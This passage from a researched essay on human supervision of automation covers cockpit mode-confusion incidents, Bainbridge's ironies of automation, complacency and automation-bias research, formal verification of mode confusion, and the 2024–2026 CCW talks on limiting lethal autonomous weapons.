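Woods and Sarter give two reasons why accidents are rare even if cockpits are prone to these breakdowns. Several things usually have to go wrong together, such as tiredness, an unusual approach and poor communication in the crew. Skilled operators also generally stop the sequence before it causes harm.

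The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *E190 airliner's high rate of descent highlights importance of monitoring autoflight system modes* describes a later case, involving an Embraer E190, that shows both the breakdown and the rescue. The pilot flying did not notice that the aircraft was starting to capture the selected altitude, and selected a higher one. This disarmed the capture, and the flight director resumed a steep descent close to high ground. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, the pilot had also switched to another descent mode by accident, and the captain missed the change because he was looking outside for terrain. The aircraft came within 1,800 feet of the ground while descending at more than 3,000 feet per minute. When the automation did not respond as they expected, the crew disconnected the autopilot and landed by hand. None of the 67 people aboard was injured.

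Christoffersen and Woods (2002) suggest in *How to make automated systems team players* that many automated systems perform adequately only because people are resourceful enough to cope with machines that communicate poorly. A safe landing of this kind could therefore be credited to the pilots' resourcefulness instead of counted as a success for automation with human supervision. Airlines and pilots told Woods and Sarter that they cope through measures such as cautionary notes, fixed recipes and rules against using certain features. If Christoffersen and Woods are right, a low accident rate is weak evidence that people can anticipate the equipment, because the operators' skill conceals its faults.

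### What a team player needs

Christoffersen and Woods ask designers to build in two properties from the start. Observability means users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, in relation to the process it controls. Directability means they can redirect the machine smoothly when they see a need to.

Woods and Sarter use "observability" for the mental work needed to extract meaning from data, and they judge a display by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for. The green label at Bangalore was on display, but anyone who read it had to work out its implications. Woods and Sarter want displays that draw attention to changes, indicate what should happen next and form patterns that a pilot can check at a glance.

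One of Woods and Sarter's examples is ice that builds up unevenly and reduces the lift on one side of an aircraft. The autopilot can compensate by applying more and more control, so the flight looks normal. The crew may learn of the problem only when the autopilot reaches the limit of its authority and they have to take over an aircraft that is already difficult to fly. A human pilot at the controls would probably have mentioned that the aircraft was getting harder to hold. An ordinary alarm is a poor substitute because it goes off at a fixed threshold, which is often too early or too late, and a sound at every automatic adjustment would be a nuisance. Woods and Sarter propose feedback that increases in stages as the automation approaches its limits.

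On directability, they object to designs that offer only full automation or full manual control, which they compare to a colleague who says "either you do it or I'll do it". An operator who steps in then has to take over the whole problem without the machine's help as the situation deteriorates. They would rather let people correct part of the machine's solution while the machine continues with the rest.

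Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, start from how people work together and list four requirements. The participants must agree to work together, usually without saying so (the "Basic Compact"). They must also be able to predict one another's actions, direct one another, and maintain "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions they share. Maintaining common ground takes effort even among people. During an army exercise that the researchers watched, an important event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander still telephoned one of his staff because he could not tell whether that person had seen it.

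The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. A machine should:

- give notice when it can no longer do its part;
- keep a usable model of what its partners intend and whether they are in difficulty;
- be predictable;
- accept direction;
- show its status and intentions;
- interpret the signals of others;
- take part in negotiating goals;
- treat plans as open to revision by everyone involved;
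- help direct attention to what matters;
- keep down the cost of all this coordination.

Some of these demands conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's habits may become harder to predict, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge, and each additional signal takes time to read. To keep the machine directable, they favour policies, which are limits on its behaviour that people can change while it is running.

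Ten demands are hard for an engineer to turn into a specification. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) reduced most of them to three properties: observability, predictability and directability. Its method begins with interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other for things they cannot do alone or could do better with help. A dependency is "hard" when the help is essential, as when a robot cannot open a door and needs someone to open it, and "soft" when the help is useful but not essential, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain.

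Designers using the method list each task and the abilities it requires, then use colours to rate how well each party could perform the task and how much the others could support that party. For the task of holding speed at Bangalore, the autothrust would rate well in speed mode and badly in open descent if a pilot was not following the flight director. The pilots could support it in either mode, and designers would next decide what the pilots needed to see and change to do so. Johnson and colleagues aim for only as much of the three properties as such relationships need, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

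The table applies the three properties to the same approach. Airbus made the change listed under predictability, and the other two changes are illustrations.

| Property | What it requires | What happened at Bangalore | A change that would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Each party can see and interpret the other's relevant state | A green label gave the mode, and the levers stayed still as power fell to idle | A display that connects idle power with the falling speed and gives the time left to act |
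| Predictability | Each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on | Resetting the altitude during a capture brought the engines to idle | The same reset keeps the current descent rate and leaves the autothrust holding the speed |
| Directability | Each party can influence what the other does | Switching off one flight director did not change the thrust mode | One action by either pilot restores speed mode |

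The three changes would have taken effect at different moments. The more predictable rule would probably have prevented the switch to idle, whether or not the pilots understood it. A better display could have helped once the speed began to fall, if the pilots had looked at it. The single action would have helped only after someone had recognised the problem, as someone at Bangalore partly did. Even without these changes, the crew still had a way to control the engines, because they could have pushed the thrust levers forward.

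Researchers are still turning these ideas into working tools. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, drew fourteen design rules from a review of 120 articles. One is to show data in context, so that a hospital monitor, for example, would not treat a marathon runner's naturally low resting heart rate as an emergency. They revised the rules after eight practitioners used them to assess five designs, and again after another thirteen each assessed two technologies. These assessments are reasonable evidence that designers can apply the rules, but not that operators of the resulting machines are surprised less often.

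### How much a machine can share

The phrase "team player" may overstate what automation can do. Human team members usually share a purpose, and they can notice when a colleague looks confused. The autothrust at Bangalore had no information about whether the pilots understood its mode. Calling such equipment a team member could encourage the mistake of Suchman's copier users, who believed the machine had noticed how their document lay on the glass.

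Some supporters of the approach have made this objection themselves. Klein and colleagues cite Billings and Woods's argument that inherent differences in people's and machines' ability to coordinate will always make such teams hard to design. Klein and colleagues also judged that no automation available in 2004 or expected soon could fully enter a Basic Compact. They thought future agents might be team members in the way that a young child or a novice can be, taking language literally and missing nuance.

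They reply, in effect, that the phrase describes a goal for designers, not the machine's inner life. A human co-pilot might mention the ice without being told to, but an autopilot will report it only if someone has designed it to. The less a machine shares with its operator, the more of this work designers have to do. Johnson and Vera (2019) add that smarter machines still need this work, because they do not automatically become simpler to use. They point out that more advanced airliners typically require longer training than their predecessors.

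This defends the requirements well but the name less well, since a designer could require a boiler gauge to be observable without calling it a colleague. Human teamwork is also a less reliable model than the name suggests. The two pilots at Bangalore had the same training and the same goal, but they failed to coordinate before the automation contributed. The pilot flying twice asked his colleague to set 6,000 feet, and his colleague did not do so. The Ministry of Civil Aviation noted that this setting would have kept the aircraft out of open descent.

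The comparison with a child now holds only in part. Current language models can follow loosely worded requests and describe their planned actions, so overly literal interpretation is much less of an obstacle than in 2004. But such a description helps an operator anticipate the machine only if it matches what the machine then does.

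## The case that supervising a machine weakens the supervisor

Better feedback helps only if the operator is still looking at the display and still knows how to respond. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge doubted that automation leaves operators this attentive and prepared. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) considers people who watch automatic equipment in industrial plants and aircraft and take over when it fails. She pointed out that an operator will not watch a screen of target values if the computer hardly ever goes wrong.

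In Bainbridge's account, a designer who thinks people are unreliable tries to remove them from the system, although designers' own errors can also be a major source of trouble. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Automating the easy parts of the job also removes the practice that made the hard parts manageable. Bainbridge argued that the remaining task is possible only for someone who is already controlling the process.

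### What the operator loses

Her account begins with manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overshoot, and the output swings around the target. Experienced operators are better at judging how large an adjustment to make and when, but this judgement fades without use. Someone who used to run the plant well but has spent years watching it run automatically may perform like a beginner when he takes over. If the output then swings, he will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or his last correction was too large. He also needs more skill than normal, because he usually takes over when something is already wrong.

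The operator also needs to know the plant well enough to invent a response to an unfamiliar fault. Bainbridge thought that people develop such knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and recall it easily only if they use it often. People forget classroom theory as they forget school subjects after the exam. The first supervisors of automated plants had usually run them by hand, and she reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. The Embraer E190 crew relied on this kind of skill when they landed by hand.

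Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They mostly kept in mind predictions of what would probably happen next and decisions about how to respond. A supervisor who has to act suddenly has none of this and must decide on minimal information. Researchers call such a person "out of the loop", meaning that he has lost track of the process because a machine has been running it. Takeover experiments measure how well people recover from this state.

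These losses happen at different speeds. A pilot who flew by hand yesterday can be out of the loop after a few minutes of inattention, while skill presumably fades over months or years. Short experiments are therefore weak evidence about skill loss. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 young adults a simple flight simulation on a computer, in which they steered a target, watched gauges and balanced fuel. Eighteen of them handed one of these tasks to the computer for ten minutes and then took it back, repeating this four times in all. They showed no lasting loss of performance, but ten minutes is far too short for a practised skill to decay.

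The case for long-term decay rests more on reports from working life. Hawley and colleagues, writing about missile crews, name skill decay and lost situation awareness as the two main problems of supervisory control. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 articles from the journal *Human Factors*, also describes people losing their knowledge of a process through inactivity. Both works report decline, but neither establishes how fast it happens or how much practice would prevent it.

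### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge argued that people cannot watch a machine for long, even though watching and calling for help seems to take much less skill than operating it. Citing research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor for unlikely faults, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

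Even an operator who never tired could not check each of a computer's decisions as it made them, because engineers install the computer to decide faster than a person and take more into account. At best, the operator can judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge asked why human judgement should determine which decisions to accept if it was too poor to make them, and called the operator's job "an impossible task". That is too strong as a general rule, because people can often recognise a bad result even when they could not have produced a better one. A taxi passenger can tell that the car is heading for the wrong town without knowing the best route to the right one. Her point holds much better for errors that look plausible.

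### How constant performance dulls attention

Operators can also miss faults because they have stopped expecting them, which researchers call complacency. The coding manual for NASA's database of aviation incidents defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested its effects in two experiments with 40 people.

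In the main design, described in the team's 1992 report, 24 participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the routine detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the routine missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

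For half the participants, the routine's reliability never changed. It detected either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each block (87.5%) or nine (56.25%), which left the participant two or seven to find. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did from the second block onwards. After the fourth block, the variable group was detecting more than 80% of the malfunctions the routine missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. The experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but did not catch up.

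The variable group made their extra detections with no measurable loss in steering, fuel management or response speed. This makes it harder to defend the constant group as having sensibly given their attention to the other tasks, as the instructions suggested.

The experiment gives less support to the popular idea that people become complacent because a machine is very reliable. Participants whose routine missed seven malfunctions in every block did no better than those whose routine missed two, although with only about six people at each constant level, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The important factor was that the routine's performance did not change. The researchers suggested that people form an early opinion of a machine and stop revising it unless something prompts them to.

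When watching the gauges was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently under every condition. But the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, and even the better routine missed a malfunction every five minutes on average, so the experiment was a poor test of how well people watch for rare faults over long periods. It therefore does little to contradict Bainbridge, or Endsley, who says in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* that people who only monitor AI systems tend to lose situation awareness. Together, the findings leave employers with an awkward choice between having people only monitor, which may bore them, and giving them other work, which may make them neglect the monitoring.

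Even people who know an automated system well can become complacent about it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email that Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, wrote after testing the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016. He wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". Within weeks, a driver who had been watching a film died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

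### When people defer to the machine

Complacency affects how much people check, while automation bias affects how they weigh what they find. Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, sometimes despite contrary evidence. It can lead to an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, or an error of commission, in which someone follows a wrong instruction.

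Kahn and colleagues also cite the prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches of the British Post Office. A faulty accounting system showed money missing, and people accepted its figures despite substantial evidence against them, even though this meant believing that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. The case only partly fits automation bias. A researcher who has studied it calls it a "gross failure of management", and an organisation can have reasons for defending its computer system that are unrelated to attention.

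The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that experts also become complacent and that simple practice does not cure this. It also reports that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful and call the problem "tractable". Both positions can be right if telling people to be careful achieves little but changing the equipment, the qualifications required or the organisation's procedures achieves more.

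### Nine failures in a career

Suppose a machine fails on average once in 5,000 hours, and an operator supervises it for 1,500 hours a year over 30 years. The expected number of failures in that career is:

N = H / M = 45,000 / 5,000 = 9

Here H is the number of hours supervised and M is the average time between failures. The operator sees a failure about once every three years and four months. If engineers make the machine ten times as reliable, N falls to 0.9. If failures occur at random, about 41% of operators would then retire without seeing one (e⁻⁰·⁹ ≈ 0.41).

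The rarer failures are also harder to recognise. Suppose a warning light comes on at every real failure but also gives a false alarm once in 500 hours. One warning in 11 is real at the original reliability, but only one in 101 is real after the tenfold improvement, so an operator who doubts the light is right more often than before. The operator has also had less practice, and the remaining failures are probably stranger, because engineers tend to start by removing the ones they understand.

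What matters for safety is the number of failures that the operator doesn't catch. If p is the share that he catches, it is:

uncaught failures = N × (1 − p)

The table assumes that p falls as the machine improves. The catch rates are invented.

| Average hours between failures | Failures in a career | Share caught | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9 | 80% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 50% | 2.25 |
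| 50,000 | 0.9 | 30% | 0.63 |

Doubling the machine's reliability increases the number of uncaught failures here, because the share that the operator misses more than doubles, from 20% to 50%. The tenfold improvement does reduce uncaught failures, but only to about a third of the original number. Any improvement of more than fivefold must reduce them, even if the operator catches nothing, because an operator who missed 20% of failures to begin with can miss at most five times that share.

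Bainbridge's remedies depended on how fast a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If failure takes only a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, operators can buy time with responses practised often on a realistic simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Tan et al. describe the opposite case, in which a system becomes less reliable without any indication and operators have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while they work.

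She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift to preserve their skill, though she expected some readers to find this laughable. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Operators can practise on simulators instead, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. She thought it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Her "final irony", which follows from the arithmetic above, is that the most successful systems, where operators seldom need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

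### Endsley's conundrum

Mica Endsley generalized this idea as the "automation conundrum". *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) restates it as the claim that, as designers add more automation and make it more dependable, the people in charge become less likely to know what they need to know and to manage a takeover. By more automation she means automation that covers more functions, runs for longer, does more of the work by itself or handles longer sequences of tasks. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a summary of her earlier paper, names complacency, excessive trust and boredom as causes that all get worse as automation improves.

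Endsley presents the conundrum as a summary of about 30 years of research, and it is best read as a tendency. The 1993 experiment supports part of it but showed no effect of reliability level within the range tested. Experiments that vary the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does, test the rest more directly.

Her 2023 article adds five ironies that concern artificial intelligence:

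- AI is still not very intelligent, so people have to make up for its weaknesses.
- The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less well people understand it.
- The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its faults.
- The more intelligent and obscure it is, the harder it is to recognise its limits and biases.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it.

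Endsley's claim about compensation adds the most to Bainbridge. She argues that people often don't know when they have lost track of a situation, so they don't know to slow down and look around. In her meta-analysis of 37 studies, people's ratings of their own situation awareness were only weakly related to objective measures of it. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness and 45% reported becoming more complacent. These could both be true, because a driver who isn't steering can look around more at some moments and pay less attention at others. The driver's awareness then varies more, and the driver has difficulty noticing when it is low.

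If new training changes a learning system's behaviour, a mental model that was accurate last month may now be wrong, a difficulty that Bainbridge's operators did not have. People can also lose the cues they use to judge information. A noisy instrument reading looks uncertain, but Endsley notes that ChatGPT gave true and false answers in the same confident prose. She cites a test from early 2023 in which it produced false accounts on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation.

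The first irony is the most outdated. Endsley wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase the information in its underlying database and predict the next words, which poorly describes current systems that write programs, run them and correct the errors they find. But the irony about compensation doesn't depend on AI being weak, and if Endsley is right, it becomes more serious as the systems improve. Some of the older problems have already reappeared in office work. According to *Ironies of Generative AI*, generative AI tools raise productivity in some studies of tasks like programming and writing, but in many others people use them ineffectively and lose productivity.

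### What falling accident rates answer

Airline flying became far safer in the decades when automation spread through the cockpit. A defender of automation can argue that if supervising machines weakened pilots badly, the accident record should show it. Endsley herself cites a count of only 26 accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding and working with the automation. If the count is complete, that is fewer than one a year worldwide.

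This is a good argument against giving the work back to people. The last row of the table shows that a much better machine with a much worse supervisor can still be safer than what it replaced. Lecture slides hosted by NASA suggest that disasters people cannot cope with may offset the benefits of automation when it works. That is possible when the gain in reliability is modest or the remaining failures are unusually harmful, but the airline record shows little sign of it. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies to look for where Bainbridge's ironies persist. Case studies can show that the problem still exists, but they cannot compare it with the accidents that automation prevented.

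But a falling accident rate is compatible with Bainbridge's claim, which was that automation can expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. She did not claim that it makes systems more dangerous overall. The accident rate depends on both how often machines fail and how often people rescue them, so it can fall even if people become less likely to rescue a failing machine. Engines, weather forecasting and ground proximity alarms also improved over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from automating the pilot's work.

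The distinction matters most when predicting how safe a new system will be. Suppose the designers of the most reliable machine in the table measured the operator's performance on the old one and assumed that he would still catch 80% of failures. They would expect 0.18 uncaught failures per career, but the actual number would be 0.63, three and a half times as many. The machine would still be an improvement, but a much smaller one than they had promised. Under the same assumption, the designers of the machine in the middle row would expect to halve the number of uncaught failures. They would instead increase it by a quarter, because their machine is reliable enough to make its supervisor inattentive but still fails too often to do without one.

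## The case for securing control before the machine is used

If people who supervise a good machine get worse at catching its failures, one response is to ask less of them when it fails. Many engineers, military officers and lawyers would secure control earlier, by checking what the machine can do and restricting where, when and on what it may act. For example, the user of a microwave oven can't predict when it will switch its power on and off during cooking, but doesn't need to, because opening the door cuts the power. The user relies on a cutoff that somebody tested beforehand and that works whether or not the user is paying attention.

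The oven has few settings and one obvious danger, but with an autopilot or a weapon, someone must find the dangerous combinations of settings and then decide which limits are strict enough to trust.

### A search for hidden disagreements

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe an incident Degani had while driving on a rainy night. Traffic was moving at about 40 miles per hour, so he set his cruise control to that speed. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten the cruise control, and nothing in the car indicated that it was engaged. He lifted his foot to let the car glide down the ramp. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control as the car sped into an intersection, which luckily was empty.

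Andre and Degani divide the control of the car's speed into five levels.

| Level | Cruise control | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls the speed |
| 2 | On, with no speed set | Controls the speed |
| 3 | On, with a speed stored but disengaged by the brake | Controls the speed |
| 4 | On and engaged, but not acting | Overrides it with the accelerator |
| 5 | On, engaged and holding the set speed | Idle |

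The driver makes every change between levels by pressing or sliding a control, except that the system moves from level four to level five by itself if the car slows to the set speed.

At levels two and four the driver is pressing the accelerator and the switches are in the same positions. If he lifts his foot at level two, the car keeps slowing down, but at level four it slows to 40 and then holds that speed. Andre and Degani say that anticipating a machine takes an accurate model of its states, a way of sensing the events that change them and a way of keeping track of the current one. They also require the display to show the current state, so that the driver needn't remember what he pressed. This standard is strict, but a driver can forget which button he pressed after ten minutes on a wet road at night. By that standard, he cannot tell whether the car will hold 40 or keep slowing, even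 if he understands the cruise control perfectly.

Degani and the engineer Michael Heymann later turned this kind of analysis into a general procedure, which they published as *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). An analyst draws the machine as a state diagram, with a box for each state and an arrow for each event that leads from one state to another. A second diagram represents the operator's idea of the machine, based on the training and the display. The analyst then runs the two together:

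(m, u) → (m′, u′)

In each pair (m, u), m is the machine's state and u is the state the operator believes it to be in. Each event, such as a button press or a fall in speed, changes both. The analyst starts from a pair in which the two agree, follows every possible event and lists every pair that can result. A pair is an error if m and u imply different behaviour in a way that matters to the operator's task. For example, a driver needs to know whether the car will hold its speed, but not how the system moves the throttle.

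The table applies this procedure to Degani's drive, assuming the driver thinks the car is under manual control whenever his foot is on the accelerator.

| Event | Machine | Driver's idea | What each implies if he lifts his foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| He switches the system on | Level 2 | Manual | The car slows down in both |
| He sets 40 mph | Level 5 | The car is holding 40 | His foot is already off, and both agree |
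| He accelerates to 60 | Level 4 | Manual | The car will settle at 40, but he expects it to go on slowing |
| He lifts his foot on the ramp | Level 4 | Manual | The same disagreement, still invisible |
| The speed falls to 40 | Level 5 | Manual | The car stops slowing, and he is surprised |

The disagreement begins in the third row, about ten minutes before the jolt. During those ten minutes the car behaved as the driver expected, so driving it could not have revealed the problem. An analyst can find the problem by comparing the diagrams, without using a car.

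The diagrams also help compare repairs. A light that came on whenever the system was engaged would distinguish level two from level four, if the driver looked at it. A designer could instead make the system disengage after a minute above the set speed. That would work for inattentive drivers too, but it would annoy those who speed up to overtake and expect the car to drop back to 40 afterwards, and drivers would have to learn a new automatic change.

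### The level-off that did not come

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used a computer to do the search. In papers published between 1999 and 2002, he used a case that Everett Palmer of NASA had recorded in a flight simulator. The crew, flying an MD-88 airliner, had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain selected that altitude, which armed the autopilot to level off there. As the aircraft came close, the autopilot began to level off, a manoeuvre called altitude capture. A fraction of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to set a new rate of climb. The aircraft went straight through 5,000 feet, and he remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm."

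It had armed, and then he had cancelled it. Three rules are enough to reproduce the event:

- Selecting an altitude arms the capture.
- Close to that altitude, an armed autopilot switches to capture mode and is no longer armed, because the capture has begun.
- Turning the wheel switches the autopilot to vertical-speed mode, whatever it was doing before.

The captain apparently assumed that once he had selected an altitude, the aircraft would level off there however fast he made it climb. It does if he turns the wheel before the capture begins, because the autopilot stays armed. But the autopilot starts the capture by itself, and if he turns the wheel just afterwards, the autopilot is left in vertical-speed mode with nothing armed, and the aircraft climbs until somebody intervenes.

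Rushby wrote down the autopilot's rules and the simplified idea for a model checker, a program that works through every combination of states a system can reach. It found the combination in which the pilot expects a level-off that the autopilot will not perform, and it listed the events that lead there. The version above has only 12 combinations (three autopilot modes of vertical speed, capture and altitude hold, armed or not, and a pilot who does or does not expect a level-off), few enough for anyone to check by hand. A system with 30 independent on-off features has more than a billion, and a person checking them would soon check only the ones that seemed likely.

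Pilots have had similar problems in real aircraft. On the Bangalore A320, changing the selected altitude during a capture cancelled the capture, and on the Embraer E190, selecting a higher altitude disarmed it. A search of this kind could have listed such sequences while the autopilot was still being designed, if the analyst had assumed that the pilot simply expects the aircraft to level off at the selected altitude.

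### What the search misses

The method's main weakness is that the operator's diagram is a guess about what people believe, and people differ. The machine's diagram comes from its specification. If an analyst bases the operator's diagram on a manual that explains the capture rule correctly, the two diagrams will match and the analyst will find no disagreement. An analyst who instead assumes that pilots forget every rarely used rule will find many disagreements, most of them harmless, and will have to judge which are worth fixing.

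The search also misses errors that leave the two diagrams in agreement. In one of the two likelier explanations of the Strasbourg crash, the captain knew that the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode but entered the wrong number. The search would not detect this, because he was right about the mode. At Bangalore, the check pilot named the active mode aloud but apparently didn't grasp what it was doing to the aircraft's speed. A basic state diagram shows the order of events but not how fast the aircraft is slowing or how many seconds remain. Engineers can add clocks and speeds, but the number of combinations then grows quickly.

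The repairs can fail for reasons that the search doesn't consider. Adding an indicator light makes two states distinguishable in the diagram of the machine, so the check passes, but the light doesn't help a person who has stopped looking at the panel. The search also doesn't test whether the diagram includes everything that can affect the machine, which was Parnas's objection to relying on specifications.

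A simulator study samples some crews in some situations, whereas a completed search covers every sequence of events that the model allows, including those no crew has met, and can establish that none leads to a certain kind of disagreement. Degani's and Rushby's examples both begin with a known incident and recover the flaw that caused it. They are good evidence that the method can find such flaws, but weak evidence of how many it would find in a new design or how much it would reduce surprises in practice.

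### Limits on what a weapon may do

Searching a weapon for confusing modes does little to predict the conditions it will meet when it arrives. Lawyers and armed forces have concentrated on restricting the circumstances in which weapons are used. The main international forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

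The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, would bar the use of lethal autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. Under the draft, states should ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets it may attack, how long and where it operates, and how many engagements it may undertake by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning while in use, and people should be able to deactivate it in time or have it disable itself.

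These clauses concern effects. A commander who sends out such a weapon doesn't have to know which vehicle it will strike or at what minute, but has to know what could happen within the limits. Some invented numbers show how the limits work. Suppose there are 20 civilian lorries in an area when the weapon arrives, that another 40 drive in every hour, and that the weapon examines each of them once. The expected number of mistaken attacks is then at most:

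min(n, (20 + 40T) × q)

Here T is the duration in hours, q is the chance that the weapon mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, and n is the largest number of engagements it may make. With an error rate of 1%, a half-hour mission exposes 40 lorries and produces at most 0.4 mistaken attacks on average. A six-hour mission exposes 260 lorries and raises that limit to 2.6, or to n if n is lower. Limiting the area also reduces the number of lorries exposed.

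The error rate has to come from tests, and it is the least reliable number in the formula because an enemy has a strong incentive to raise it. If the enemy disguises its military vehicles so well that the weapon mistakes one civilian lorry in five for one of them, the half-hour mission would produce eight mistaken attacks without a cap, but no more than two with a cap of two. The cap holds even if everybody was wrong about how well the weapon recognises targets. But it has to cover the whole operation, because a hundred weapons with a cap of two each could still make 200 mistaken attacks.

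Testers also need to know which equipment makes up the weapon. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari's analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, examines the definition the expert group finally adopted. Under it, weapons and other equipment "operating together" count as one autonomous system if they can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded a weather station that sends a missile battery data the battery does not need. In a modern network, one sensor may find the target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack, depending on circumstances. Sari points out that it may be impossible to determine beforehand which combination will make up the weapon. The group's chair maintained that the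 new wording means the same as the old. If Sari is right, a state could test every component thoroughly and still send an untested combination into battle.

### The Red Cross's line between objects and people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts only part of the case for prior control. In its August 2026 *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, the ICRC urged states to keep the clause on anticipating and limiting effects and the requirements for testing in realistic and variable conditions. It also proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to be triggered by people, and a rule restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

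The second proposal would restore and tighten a restriction in the December text, which would have confined these weapons to military objects. The expert group had removed that restriction from the draft report of July 2026. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries soldiers but is protected once it goes back to carrying civilians. An assessment made before launch may therefore be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. A tank, by contrast, is very likely to be a military objective at both times.

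A person's status can change faster than a bus's, for instance when a soldier is wounded or surrenders. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. Georgia Haines, one of its legal advisers, said in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that with present technology these systems cannot understand contextual signals as a human can. Suchman's objection that the rules of war presuppose judgement supports the same conclusion. The ICRC's reasoning depends on how long a judgement made in advance stays true and whether the weapon would detect a change, rather than on machines being bad at perception in general.

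The distinction is imperfect, because people sit in tanks and a crew may be trying to surrender when the weapon arrives. The ICRC claims only that the risk of hitting something protected is significantly lower for such objects. This seems right, and the distinction allows considerable automation at sea, in air defence and against armour, while excluding the uses in which a prior assessment is least likely to remain valid.

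### What the September report kept

The expert group adopted its non-binding report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) credits the report with defining the weapons, stating that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and setting out restrictions on systems that cannot comply. It also lists what was removed from the text and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes.

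| Matter | Rolling text of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" needed | Human control and judgement needed |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular the law of war | The law of war only |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | No reference to design and development |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | No reference |
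| Knowing the system | Testing, so that people understand its capabilities, limits and anticipated effects | A requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects, but no reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability |

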